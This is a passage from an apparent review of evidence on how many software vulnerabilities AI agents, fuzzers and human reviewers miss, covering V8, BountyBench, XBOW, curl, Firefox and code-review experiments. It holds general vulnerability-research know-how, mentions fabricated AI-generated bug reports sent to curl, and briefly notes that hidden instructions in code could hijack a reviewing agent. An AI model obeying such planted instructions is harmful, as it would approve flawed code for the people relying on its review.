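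The method also assumes that finding a flaw with one tool doesn't make the other any more or less likely to find it. Shared blind spots violate this assumption and make the estimate too low. Imagine a program with 100 flaws, 50 of which neither tool can ever find. Each tool independently finds 60% of the other 50, or 30 flaws, and 18 of these are the same. The estimate is:

30 × 30 / 18 = 50

The method correctly estimates the number of findable flaws but misses the other 50. It can also undercount when every flaw is findable. If the flaws that are hard for one tool to find also tend to be hard for the other, both will find mostly the easy ones. Their findings will then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low.

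Let *p* and *q* be the two tools' chances of finding a particular flaw. For a large number of flaws:

Estimated total / true total ≈ (average *p* × average *q*) / average of (*p* × *q*)

In the example, *p* and *q* are both 0.6 for half of the flaws and zero for the rest, so each averages 0.3. The product of these averages is 0.09, and the average of *p* × *q* is 0.18, so the estimate is 0.09 / 0.18, or half, of the true total.

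Fuzzilli and Big Sleep probably miss some of the same flaws. Both send their findings to a system that sorts crashes, so both could easily miss a flaw that never causes a crash.

However, if flaws that are easy for one tool tend to be hard for the other, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. This is a serious possibility for V8, given the evidence that fuzzers and agents have different strengths. Fixing a flaw before the second tool can find it also makes the estimate too high. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their sizes, so the estimate of 36 could be too high or too low.

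AFuzz provides more direct evidence that Fuzzilli and Big Sleep miss bugs. Fuzzilli had been testing V8 for years and Big Sleep had already searched it, but only three of the 40 bugs AFuzz found were duplicates. Most of the 40 didn't earn a security reward, so the count can't be compared directly with the estimated number of missed vulnerabilities.

### Agents and fuzzers working together

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems to find and repair flaws automatically. Team Atlanta, which won the final in 2025, combined language model agents with fuzzing. One part of its entry, Gondar, searched Java programs and found three previously unknown flaws in real projects during the competition.

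Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a later, controlled test of Gondar on 54 flaws in 22 open-source Java projects. Of these, 19 were publicly reported vulnerabilities, 20 came from the competition, and the team planted the other 15, which it based on real examples. A flaw counted as found only if the system produced an input that exploited it.

The team first ran Jazzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Java, on its own. Jazzer found 8 of the 54 flaws with 3 processor cores and 12 hours for each target, and again found 8 with 50 cores and 24 hours. In half of the targets, it reached 95% of its final coverage within 15 minutes.

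The larger run never reached 25 of the flaws. It reached another 21 but failed to trigger them, usually because they required input with a particular structure and meaning, such as a valid archive with the right contents. Libwebp posed the same problem, though for these flaws a model could often work out what input the program expected.

Gondar adds agents that read the code and write inputs, which Jazzer then varies. The agents also learn from the inputs that Jazzer finds. The combination found far more flaws, even with cheap models:

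| System | Flaws found, of 54 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer alone, larger run | 8 | $3,264 |
| Gondar with GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 | 35 | $392 |
| Gondar with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 to 41 | About $2,400 to $3,100 |

The agents and the fuzzer, Jazzer, found seven of the flaws only by working together. One was in Apache ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. An agent recognised the kind of flaw and wrote inputs that almost triggered it, and Jazzer then triggered it by randomly changing those inputs.

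Removing the agent that writes inputs to reach vulnerable code reduced the number of flaws reached from 42 to 29. Removing the agent that tries to turn those inputs into working attacks reduced the number of flaws found from 37 to 18.

Another agent filters out code locations that an attacker couldn't exploit. Together with static analysis, it cut thousands of candidates to a few hundred and kept more than 96% of the exploitable ones. It discarded far fewer real flaws than VulTrial's debate did, perhaps because Gondar's agent has to base each rejection on specific evidence in the source code. However, the two filters worked on different kinds of findings.

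Adding agents may also have caused Gondar to miss a couple of flaws that Jazzer found alone, though chance could explain the difference. Gondar found 35 of the 46 flaws that Jazzer had missed, and no version of Gondar found more than 41 in total. It therefore found at most six of the eight flaws that Jazzer had found alone, unless the figure of 35 combines several versions.

The test probably favours Gondar. Team Atlanta built both the system and the list of flaws, and more than a third of the list came from the competition that Gondar was designed for. The models may also have seen some of the public vulnerabilities in training. None of this explains why Jazzer found no more flaws with 17 times as many cores, but it makes the lead of 41 to 8 a poor guide to results on other programs. On V8, where the fuzzer already generates valid JavaScript, the gap was only 45 to 37.

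## What do bug bounties show?

A bug bounty programme rewards outsiders who report vulnerabilities in an organisation's software. The reports concern real systems, and the organisation decides which reports are genuine, so bounty records are more realistic than most benchmarks. But they are a poor measure of what agents miss, because they leave out every search that found nothing.

Some of the clearest evidence of missed vulnerabilities comes from curl, a program for transferring data over the internet. In August 2026, AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI reported no further vulnerabilities in curl. Within days, AISLE's AI tool found six. This shows that AI tools can miss flaws in a program they have searched, but not that people would do better without AI. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says AI played some part in every vulnerability report the project received in the preceding few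 months.

### What bounty records leave out

A bounty hunter sends the organisation a description of a flaw and the steps to reproduce it. Its staff try to confirm the problem, judge how serious it is and decide whether to pay. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) says that the reports are often unclear and that checking one can take weeks or months. Many organisations use HackerOne, a platform that handles the reports and ranks the people who send them.

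In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) says that curl's bug bounty programme received almost 600 reports in just over six years, and that only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities.

Bounty records don't list every program an agent searched or every flaw those programs contained, so we can't use them to calculate the agent's recall. Suppose two agents each report ten flaws, but one searched 20 websites and the other 2,000. Their records would look the same, although the second agent probably missed far more.

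Testers also choose their own targets. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours with two free AI models. With advice from one of the models, Otto avoided Linux, which thousands of researchers already examine, and chose a complex file-management plugin with about 40,000 installations. The flaw was real, but finding it doesn't show how the same models would do on the software Otto avoided.

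Programme rules keep other flaws out of the records. GitHub's *Raising the bar* asks testers for a working demonstration of harm. GitHub closes reports in certain categories as "Not Applicable", which can lower the tester's reputation on HackerOne. A tester who suspects a flaw but can't prove it therefore has a reason not to report it.

Programmes usually credit only the first person to report a flaw and close later reports as duplicates. If a programme instead published everyone who had independently found each flaw, researchers could use the overlap to estimate how many flaws everyone had missed, as with the two tools on V8.

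Reports may also drop for reasons unrelated to the software. The curl project received almost no vulnerability reports in July 2026 because its maintainers had announced that they were taking the month off from handling them.

### BountyBench

Zhang and colleagues turned bounty reports into a controlled test. They rebuilt 25 real systems and added 40 vulnerabilities for which organisations had paid between $10 and $30,485. They then gave eight agents three separate tasks:

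- **Detect:** find a vulnerability and write a working attack, with no information about the flaw.
- **Exploit:** write a working attack, given the bounty report on the flaw.
- **Patch:** repair a flaw, given its details.

The agents could read the code and use the running system in all three tasks. They had up to three attempts at each.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
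| Codex with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom scaffold with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom scaffold with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Custom scaffold with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom scaffold with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

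The best detection score was five out of 40. Detection was always going to be harder than exploitation, because an agent had to find the flaw and then exploit it as well. Dividing the two scores gives a very rough idea of how often an agent found a listed flaw at all:

Share found ≈ detect score / exploit score

Codex with o3 found an estimated 26% of the flaws (12.5 / 47.5), and the custom scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet found about 7% (5 / 67.5). These estimates assume that the agents could exploit the flaws they found as often as the flaws they had read about. If that is even roughly true, most of the failures came from not finding the flaw.

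The scoring method also lowered detection scores. In Lunary, a platform for AI developers and one of the systems tested, a user could delete another organisation's project. The benchmark ran an agent's attack on the vulnerable version and on a version with the missing permission check added. If the attack worked only on the vulnerable version, the benchmark credited the agent with finding the listed flaw. An agent could also succeed by causing obvious damage, such as making the server unavailable. But an agent got no credit for finding a real, unlisted flaw with less obvious effects, and the systems had an average of only 1.6 listed flaws each.

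Telling the agents what type of weakness to look for nearly doubled the total bounty value of the flaws they detected, from $9,700 to $18,705. These totals count a bounty once for each agent that found the flaw. Flaws that became public after the models' training ended accounted for $7,920 of the $9,700 detected without the hint, so the agents can't have remembered most of the answers.

Refusals don't explain the low scores either. Five of the eight agents never refused a task on safety grounds, and they detected between 0% and 5% of the flaws. The scaffold may have mattered more, since o3 found five flaws when it ran in Codex and none when it ran in the custom scaffold.

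All these models are now long out of date, so their detection scores are useful only as history. The gap between the tasks still appears in the EVMbench results from 2026.

### XBOW at the top of the leaderboard

In 2025, an automated penetration tester from the company XBOW ranked first in the US on HackerOne. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reports that it then ranked first worldwide for the second quarter. The tool did black-box testing and competed with thousands of people.

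XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the results of nearly 1,060 reports:

| Result | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed by the organisation | 130 |
| Accepted, but not fixed | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative, but not accepted as a vulnerability | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Organisations had decided on 886 of these reports and accepted 433, or 49%. The share rises to 72% if we count duplicates as correct, since a duplicate usually describes a real flaw that somebody else reported first. Either figure is respectable for black-box testing, but XBOW's own numbers conflict with its claim that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue.

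The severity figures have a similar problem. XBOW lists 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low-severity reports from the previous 90 days. These add up to 885, about twice as many as organisations had accepted, so they must include many reports that were duplicates, undecided or rejected. A third of the 885 are listed as high or critical, but XBOW doesn't give the severity of the accepted reports alone.

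XBOW's security team also reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. XBOW doesn't say how many findings the team rejected, so the acceptance rate measures the agent and its reviewers together.

XBOW automated much of the checking. For example, when the agent reported a way to run a script in a visitor's browser, XBOW opened the page in a real browser to see whether the script ran. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW, who credits the success to such checks and advises against relying on a language model to judge whether it has found a vulnerability.

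According to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting*, HackerOne's ranking awards points for the number and complexity of the bugs a tester finds. These points don't measure recall, because an automated tester can search thousands of sites at once and collect many points even if it misses most of the flaws on each site. XBOW also built a scoring system to pick promising targets, using signs such as login forms and the number of pages it could reach. One programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW.

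After reaching first place, XBOW stopped pursuing the ranking. Waisman writes that the tool should free penetration testers to look for new kinds of vulnerability and "the application-specific bugs that matter most". This is a concession from a company that sells the tool, and it matches the results of the smart contract audits.

### From fake reports to real ones at curl

The quality of AI reports to the curl project changed quickly. During 2025, the project received more and more reports that people had generated with AI and apparently not checked. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) gives an example that located the bug in a function that didn't exist, included invented debugger output, and described a crash that never happened.

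LWN, a Linux news site, describes Stenberg's attempts to stop these reports. A form that asked whether the reporter had used AI worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming reduced the problem but didn't end it. The project closed its bounty programme on 1 February 2026.

Some AI-assisted reports were already useful by then. In 2025, Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible problems he had found with several AI tools. Willison counted 49 completed code changes that credited the list (*Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*). Most of the problems were small bugs, and Stenberg thought one or two might be security flaws. Rogers's list may have been better than the fake reports partly because of the tools and partly because of the person using them.

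In March 2026, curl resumed accepting reports through HackerOne. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that invalid AI reports had stopped being a problem, although nearly all reports now involved AI. About 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of the same post. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024.

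The new difficulty was deciding which bugs were vulnerabilities. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for flaws, sent curl 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

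The scanner's precision was 11% for vulnerabilities but 91% for bugs of any kind. The one completely wrong report described the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it reported.

Curl's maintainers had also started to reject vulnerabilities that were very unlikely to affect anyone, because they were receiving so many reports. Some AI reports describe combinations of options that no real application would use. A report that counted as a low-severity vulnerability in spring might count as an ordinary bug in autumn, so curl's confirmation rates are hard to compare over time.

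The project still confirmed 81 vulnerabilities from January to mid-November 2026. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language would have prevented only 14 of them.

Since 26 October, people have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws in curl publicly. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) says the change was necessary because the maintainers were overloaded. It may also make curl's records more useful to researchers, who can now read the discussion of rejected reports as well as accepted ones, though they still can't see the searches that found nothing.

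### What later testers found in curl

A flaw found after an AI scan counts as a miss only if the flawed code existed at the time and the scan covered it. For a miss to show that people catch what agents don't, the person who found the flaw must also have worked without AI. Many of the curl cases meet or probably meet the first two conditions, but not the third.

In the best-documented scan, in early May 2026, someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to scan curl on the project's behalf. Stenberg reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the scan covered 178,000 lines of code. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, which was minor, and judged another to be an ordinary bug and the other three to be false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described.

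The next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project according to AISLE (2026). If all of them were in the code that Mythos scanned, it had found one of them. That comparison is harsh because Mythos did one scan, while many testers had several more weeks. Developers may also have fixed some of the flaws before the scan.

At least one of the June flaws was in an area that the Mythos report listed as covered. To save time, curl reuses an existing connection if its settings match those of a new request. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8932* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that curl failed to compare some settings for the private key that identifies a user, and could therefore reuse a connection that it should have rejected. The project publishes a CVE when it releases the fix, so the flaw must have been in an earlier release and was very probably in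 the code that Mythos read.

An agent may miss such vulnerabilities because it expects to find little and so searches less carefully, as a human auditor might. The scan's notes begin by describing curl as one of the most heavily tested programs of its kind, and finding anything in its most-used parts as "unlikely". Connection reuse wasn't among the parts listed, and nobody has tested whether low expectations affected this scan.

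According to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), Stenberg wrote on 24 August that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Three vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. AISLE then ran its own system and by the following day had sent 29 reports, six of which became CVEs.

AISLE sells this system and has an interest in the comparison, but the curl project's figures support the count. The 2 September release fixed nine vulnerabilities, which matches the three already pending plus AISLE's six.

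The next release, on 14 October, fixed 22 vulnerabilities. Any of these flaws with a CVE must have been in the 2 September version or an earlier one. The 2 September version came out only nine days after the empty results, so most of the 22 flaws were probably already in the code on 24 August. AISLE attributes 18 of the CVEs published on 14 October to its audit. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) confirms that AISLE has found more of curl's CVEs than any other group or person.

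The most serious flaw in the October release was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner and reported it on 15 September. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that curl could keep using memory it had already released after an upload over HTTP/2, a protocol that handles several transfers on one connection. In rare conditions, a malicious server could use this to run its own code on the user's machine.

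| Flaws | Earlier AI search | Was the code there, and did the search cover it? | Did the finder use AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection reuse, June | Mythos, May | Very probably | Probably, like almost all reporters by then |
| AISLE's six, August | Mythos and Codex Security, August | Code very probably there, coverage unpublished | Yes |
| High-severity HTTP/2 flaw, September | Mythos, May and August | HTTP/2 covered in May, but the flaw may be newer. Code very probably there in August, coverage unpublished | Yes |

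The August results are hard to interpret because nobody has published what Mythos and Codex Security were asked to do. They may have searched the whole program or only checked recent changes. AISLE's engineers, by contrast, had worked on curl for about a year. Stenberg also credits AISLE's "team of skilled humans", so its results don't come from an agent alone. Still, AISLE apparently didn't report the HTTP/2 flaw before Tong did, even though it started searching three weeks earlier.

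### Flaws from hacking contests

Hacking contests might provide better evidence of what people can find. At Pwn2Own, contestants win money by successfully attacking current versions of widely used products in front of judges. The organisers then check whether they or the vendor already knew about the flaws.

*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that contestants demonstrated 47 previously unknown flaws in May and won $1,298,250. One team earned $100,000 for combining two flaws to break into Microsoft SharePoint, and another earned $200,000 for an attack on VMware ESXi, which runs several virtual computers on one machine. Other entries succeeded against Windows 11, Red Hat Linux and OpenAI's Codex.

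These results show that skilled teams could still find serious flaws in well-tested products. But Childs doesn't say whether a frontier model had already scanned the products, whether such a scan covered the flawed code, or whether the contestants used AI, so we can't count the 47 flaws as ones that agents missed and people found.

In an essay on the future of software security, Aas (2026) doubts that human researchers would reduce the number of vulnerabilities in a program more effectively than language models would. Aas expects projects with enough money and motivation to remove most of their existing vulnerabilities, perhaps as many as 95%, by the end of 2026, and cites Firefox as a project doing this well.

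Firefox would be a good test of this view, because its developers have used frontier models extensively since February 2026. Vulners, which collects security news, lists a report that Mythos found 271 previously unknown flaws in the browser. It also lists a report that some researchers turned away from Pwn2Own for lack of space published their own attacks on Firefox. These attacks would be direct evidence that people can still find what agents miss if the models had searched the affected code and the researchers had worked without AI, but neither is clear from the news items.

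## What do human reviewers miss?

People miss vulnerabilities too, even in short pieces of code. In two experiments, most developers who weren't told to think about security overlooked the flaws in a code change they reviewed. In larger programs, flaws can go unnoticed for years. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, and some of the bugs Mozilla has found with AI were 15 or 20 years old.

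Neither result shows how many flaws a professional auditor would miss. The experiments mostly tested ordinary developers, and the Firefox count leaves out the flaws people had already found and fixed.

### Experiments with developers

Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so human reviewers face the same trade-off between recall and precision as agents do.

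*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether developers notice a flaw during ordinary code review. The 146 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The researchers didn't mention security to them.

Each participant reviewed code with one of two flaws, assigned at random. In one version, the program put a user's text directly into a database query, a mistake that appears in many textbooks. In the other, an employee could buy a negative number of holiday days, so the company would pay the employee instead of charging them. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again.

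| Result | Database query | Negative number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found after the warning | 13 of 80 (16%) | 7 of 66 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 of 80 (19%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |

Both flaws occurred because the program didn't check its input. The difference was probably that most developers had seen the first one before. Semgrep suggested a similar explanation for why models noticed missing ownership checks in file downloads but not elsewhere.

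The warning helped some participants, who said they had been looking for other kinds of problem. But 60 of the 146 still missed the flaw when they knew there was one. Years of professional experience didn't significantly predict success in the first review. Developers did better if they reviewed code often or usually thought about vulnerabilities while programming.

A second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested whether instructions and checklists help reviewers. The 150 participants reviewed a code change with two flaws: it wrote sensitive user data to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. One group received no security instructions, and the other three were asked to look for security problems. Of those three, one also received a general checklist with 22 items, and another received a shorter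 checklist that covered only points relevant to this change.

| Instructions | Sensitive data in the log | Outdated password protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Same, with the general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Same, with the tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

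Braz and colleagues say that instructions made developers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this is an odds ratio, which compares finds per miss. Without instructions, participants made 8 of 66 possible finds, and the three instructed groups together made 127 of 234:

Odds ratio = (127 / 107) / (8 / 58) ≈ 8.6

The share of possible finds rose from 12% to 54%, a large effect for an instruction that takes almost no effort to add.

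The checklists made no significant difference, although both contained items that pointed to the two flaws. A checklist also did not help the DeepSeek model that Liu and Gao tested.

These experiments don't measure how professional auditors perform. The participants reviewed unfamiliar code online for a $5 donation to charity, and few were security specialists. Auditors know they are looking for vulnerabilities and may spend weeks on one project, but they still miss some. The auditors in Dedaub's test missed at least 16 of the 77 serious flaws on the combined list.

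### Security in everyday code review

Outside experiments, developers may rarely think about security unless someone asks. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, 105 of whom worked on software where security mattered. When asked what they focused on in code review, only nine mentioned security. Once the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always considered it.

Braz and colleagues cite research in which only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, concerned possible security flaws. They also cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects that concluded that code review reduces security bugs. So code review can improve security even if reviewers miss a lot.

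Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem, and their relevant experience seems to matter more than their number. According to Linus's Law, every bug will be obvious to someone if enough people look at the code. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* tests this on 159,254 Chromium reviews and 667 vulnerabilities that reached users. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to contain a vulnerability, even after accounting for file size. Developers may ask more people to review risky files, so this doesn't show that extra reviewers do harm. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously worked on security fixes.

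### What AI found in Firefox

Mozilla first used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox, which led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs. It then tried Mythos Preview and found 271 vulnerabilities in the initial evaluation, which it fixed in Firefox 150, released in April. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

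Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April altogether. It divides 111 of them roughly equally between three sources, so the middle rows of this table are approximate:

| How the bug was found | Bugs fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | About 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as fuzzing | About 37 |
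| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

In 2025, Mozilla usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month, or 240 to 360 over the year. Mythos's first evaluation therefore found about as many as Mozilla fixed in a year. But Mythos was searching code that had accumulated flaws over decades, so it is unlikely to keep finding them at this rate.

Human reviewers missed some of these bugs for many years. One was a 15-year-old bug in the browser code that displays captions for groups of form fields. It appeared only when unusual conditions occurred together in distant parts of the program. Another was a 20-year-old bug in the code for XSLT, a language for converting documents from one format to another. For years, fuzzers had also missed a bug in how the browser displays tables, although a very small test case could trigger it.

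We know only in general terms what earlier checks covered. Mozilla's security team looks for bugs every day with fuzzers and manual inspection, and outside researchers can earn bounties for reporting them. One of the flaws was in code that researchers inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively. But Mozilla doesn't list which files people had read with security in mind. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says finding bugs by reading source code is slow and depends on a small number of experts. Some of the old bugs may therefore have survived because no expert had studied that code, rather than because one had missed them.

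Mozilla rates certain memory errors as high severity without building an attack to test them, so the rating doesn't mean that an attacker could take over the browser. An attacker would usually need to combine several flaws to do that. The same is true of bugs that people find, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the AI's results.

Mozilla's engineers helped choose which files and functions to scan and refined the system as reports came in. The system runs test cases to check whether a suspected bug is real. In its basic instruction, it tells the model that a particular part of the code contains a bug and asks the model to find it. The developers in the 2021 experiment received a similar warning before their second look, and 20 of the 80 who had missed the flaw then found it.

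Mozilla's conclusion is stronger than the numbers alone can support. Mozilla says it hasn't found any category of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos can't, and it hasn't seen the model find a bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. These are judgements about what each can do, not about how many flaws each would find in a given time. They also come from work on a browser. Finding a broken business rule in a smart contract is a different task from finding serious browser bugs, many of which are memory errors that a test can confirm automatically.

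### What AI found at Microsoft

The news organisation ProPublica viewed a recording of an internal Microsoft meeting from May 2026. According to a slide, in April alone Mythos Preview had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, which organisations use to share and manage documents. Microsoft planned to deal with roughly 300 moderate ones later.

An engineering manager at the meeting said that the bugs were "not profound and exotic" but that many were exploitable. If so, skilled people could probably have found many of them with enough time. ProPublica doesn't say which parts of SharePoint people had previously reviewed, but it reports that many Microsoft products contain decades-old code and that the team handling vulnerability reports has long been understaffed. Too little attention could therefore explain many of the bugs.

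Operating systems contain similar flaws. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that an AI system called MDASH helped the company's researchers find 16 new vulnerabilities in the parts of Windows that handle networking and logins. Four were critical and could let an attacker run code from another machine. MDASH uses more than 100 specialised agents and several models. It also found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in a test, with no false alarms, though planted flaws tend to be easier to find.

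Windows isn't open source, so most outside researchers have had to study it without the source code. Linux is a better test of public review because anyone can read its code, yet the flaw Anthropic's models found in its eBPF verifier had been there since 2020.

### Are the flaws that AI finds different?

Google's data suggests that many of the flaws people have left for AI to find are serious. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and the types of vulnerability found. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that the flaws AI finds are more likely than others to enable remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*,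 reports that half of the flaws AI finds are of this kind.

This may partly reflect where people use AI. A company with limited access to a powerful model is likely to start with its most exposed software, and an agent can confirm many memory errors by running a test. Both factors would lead agents to find more serious flaws than people do, even if the two were equally skilled.

The number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month also rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026) in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. These totals include flaws that people found without AI, so they can't show how many of these flaws human reviewers had missed.

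A flaw that could do serious damage won't necessarily be used in an attack. Companies often use AI to find flaws in their own software and can fix them before attackers learn about them. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* describes an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, which found that AI-discovered flaws were no more or less likely to be exploited than others in the first half of 2026.

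### Should agents replace human reviewers?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the most sweeping case for replacing human reviewers, though it covers the routine review of code changes, not specialised security audits. Monperrus argues that agents can find defects, enforce standards and explain changes to colleagues more cheaply than people can. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working time on review. As agents write more code, Monperrus expects human reviewers to become a bottleneck and approve changes without examining them properly.

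The experiments with developers support part of this argument, because participants without security instructions missed most of the flaws. But a simple instruction greatly improved their results, so some of the weakness comes from how organisations ask people to review code.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Monperrus presents no new experiment and cites Lin and colleagues' test of ARTEMIS for the claim that AI scanners already outperform many manual reviewers on standard vulnerability benchmarks. That test compared agents with penetration testers, not code reviewers. Monperrus also calls agent reviews deterministic, meaning the same code always gets the same result, but only 56 of 243 findings appeared in all ten of IBM's identical runs.

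Monperrus accepts that an agent may approve flawed code without expressing any doubt, and suggests requiring several different agents to agree before a change goes ahead. This should help when models find different flaws, as they did in Echo's test, but it wouldn't have helped with the 19 ownership flaws that all five of Semgrep's models missed. An attacker could also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code itself, a risk that people don't face in the same way.

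Aas makes a narrower claim, doubting that human researchers would do better than language models at reducing a program's vulnerabilities. The results from Firefox and curl support this for well-known software whose developers can afford to use AI extensively. But Aas says that models still often misjudge how serious or exploitable a bug is, and that AI audits don't replace better design.

Mozilla made such a design change in Firefox. Human researchers had reported several ways to escape the browser's sandbox, which isolates websites from the rest of the computer, by tampering with shared objects in its code, so Mozilla locked these objects by default. It later checked its AI system's logs and found many attempts to use the same approach, all of which had failed.

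The main argument for keeping human reviewers is that people know what a program is for. Anthropic's test of logic bugs supports this, since Mythos 5 found nearly twice as many when it knew the relevant rule. Agents auditing smart contracts also still miss business logic flaws.

However, human reviewers don't always use this kind of knowledge. Anyone can understand that an employee shouldn't be able to buy a negative number of holiday days, but 45 of 66 developers never noticed that the code allowed it. Agents can also work out some of the context. In one of the Firefox flaws, the browser's most privileged process opened an image from a less trusted process, and finding the flaw meant judging how far to trust each part of the program.

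People can also share their knowledge without reading every line of code. They could write down a program's rules and let agents look for violations, although developers will leave out any rule they never considered.

Monperrus would keep human review for high-stakes decisions and for changes that depend on requirements the agents haven't been given. That exception could cover many of the logic bugs that agents miss. The evidence supports using agents for much of the routine search, but not removing the people who understand what the software should do.

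Comparing agents with people who work without them is also becoming harder, because Dedaub's auditors and nearly everyone who reports flaws to curl now use AI. Testing agents on older audits avoids this problem but increases the risk of contamination. A fairer test would give the same new code to auditors working alone, agents working alone, and auditors using agents. Without the third group, researchers can't tell how many of the agents' misses an auditor would catch, or how many flaws an auditor would overlook because an agent had marked the code safe.

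## What does a report of no findings prove?

A null result, meaning a test that reports no vulnerability, is stronger evidence that a program has no flaws if the tester would probably have found any that were there. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of containing one serious flaw. A null result from an agent that finds half of such flaws lowers that chance to 33%. If the agent finds 90% of them, a null result lowers it to 9%.

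These figures assume that the agent examined the vulnerable code, but an empty report alone doesn't show that it did. A mathematical proof gives firmer assurance, but only about the property it states and under the conditions it assumes. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs that certain test programs for 123 open-source libraries can't crash under specified conditions, but the libraries could still contain other kinds of flaw.

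### Why a report can be empty

A report may contain no findings for any of these reasons:

- The program has no serious flaw.
- The flaw is outside the scope of the test.
- The agent examined the vulnerable code and missed the flaw.
- The agent never reached the vulnerable code.
- The run failed for a technical reason.
- The model, or a safety filter around it, declined the task.
- The agent found the flaw, but a filter discarded the finding or nobody has reviewed it yet.

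Only the first of these is good news, and the client usually can't tell which one applies. In Finifter and Wagner's comparison, for example, the human reviewer missed eight flaws because those flaws were in components outside the review's scope. On Sequence, Opus 4.6 read the relevant code but marked the flawed component as secure.

Agents can also fail to reach code that is in scope. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies, which found that agents lose track of credentials, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack. An agent that logs in to a website and later loses the session can no longer test the pages behind the login. It may still finish normally, and its report could look the same as one from an agent that tested every page.

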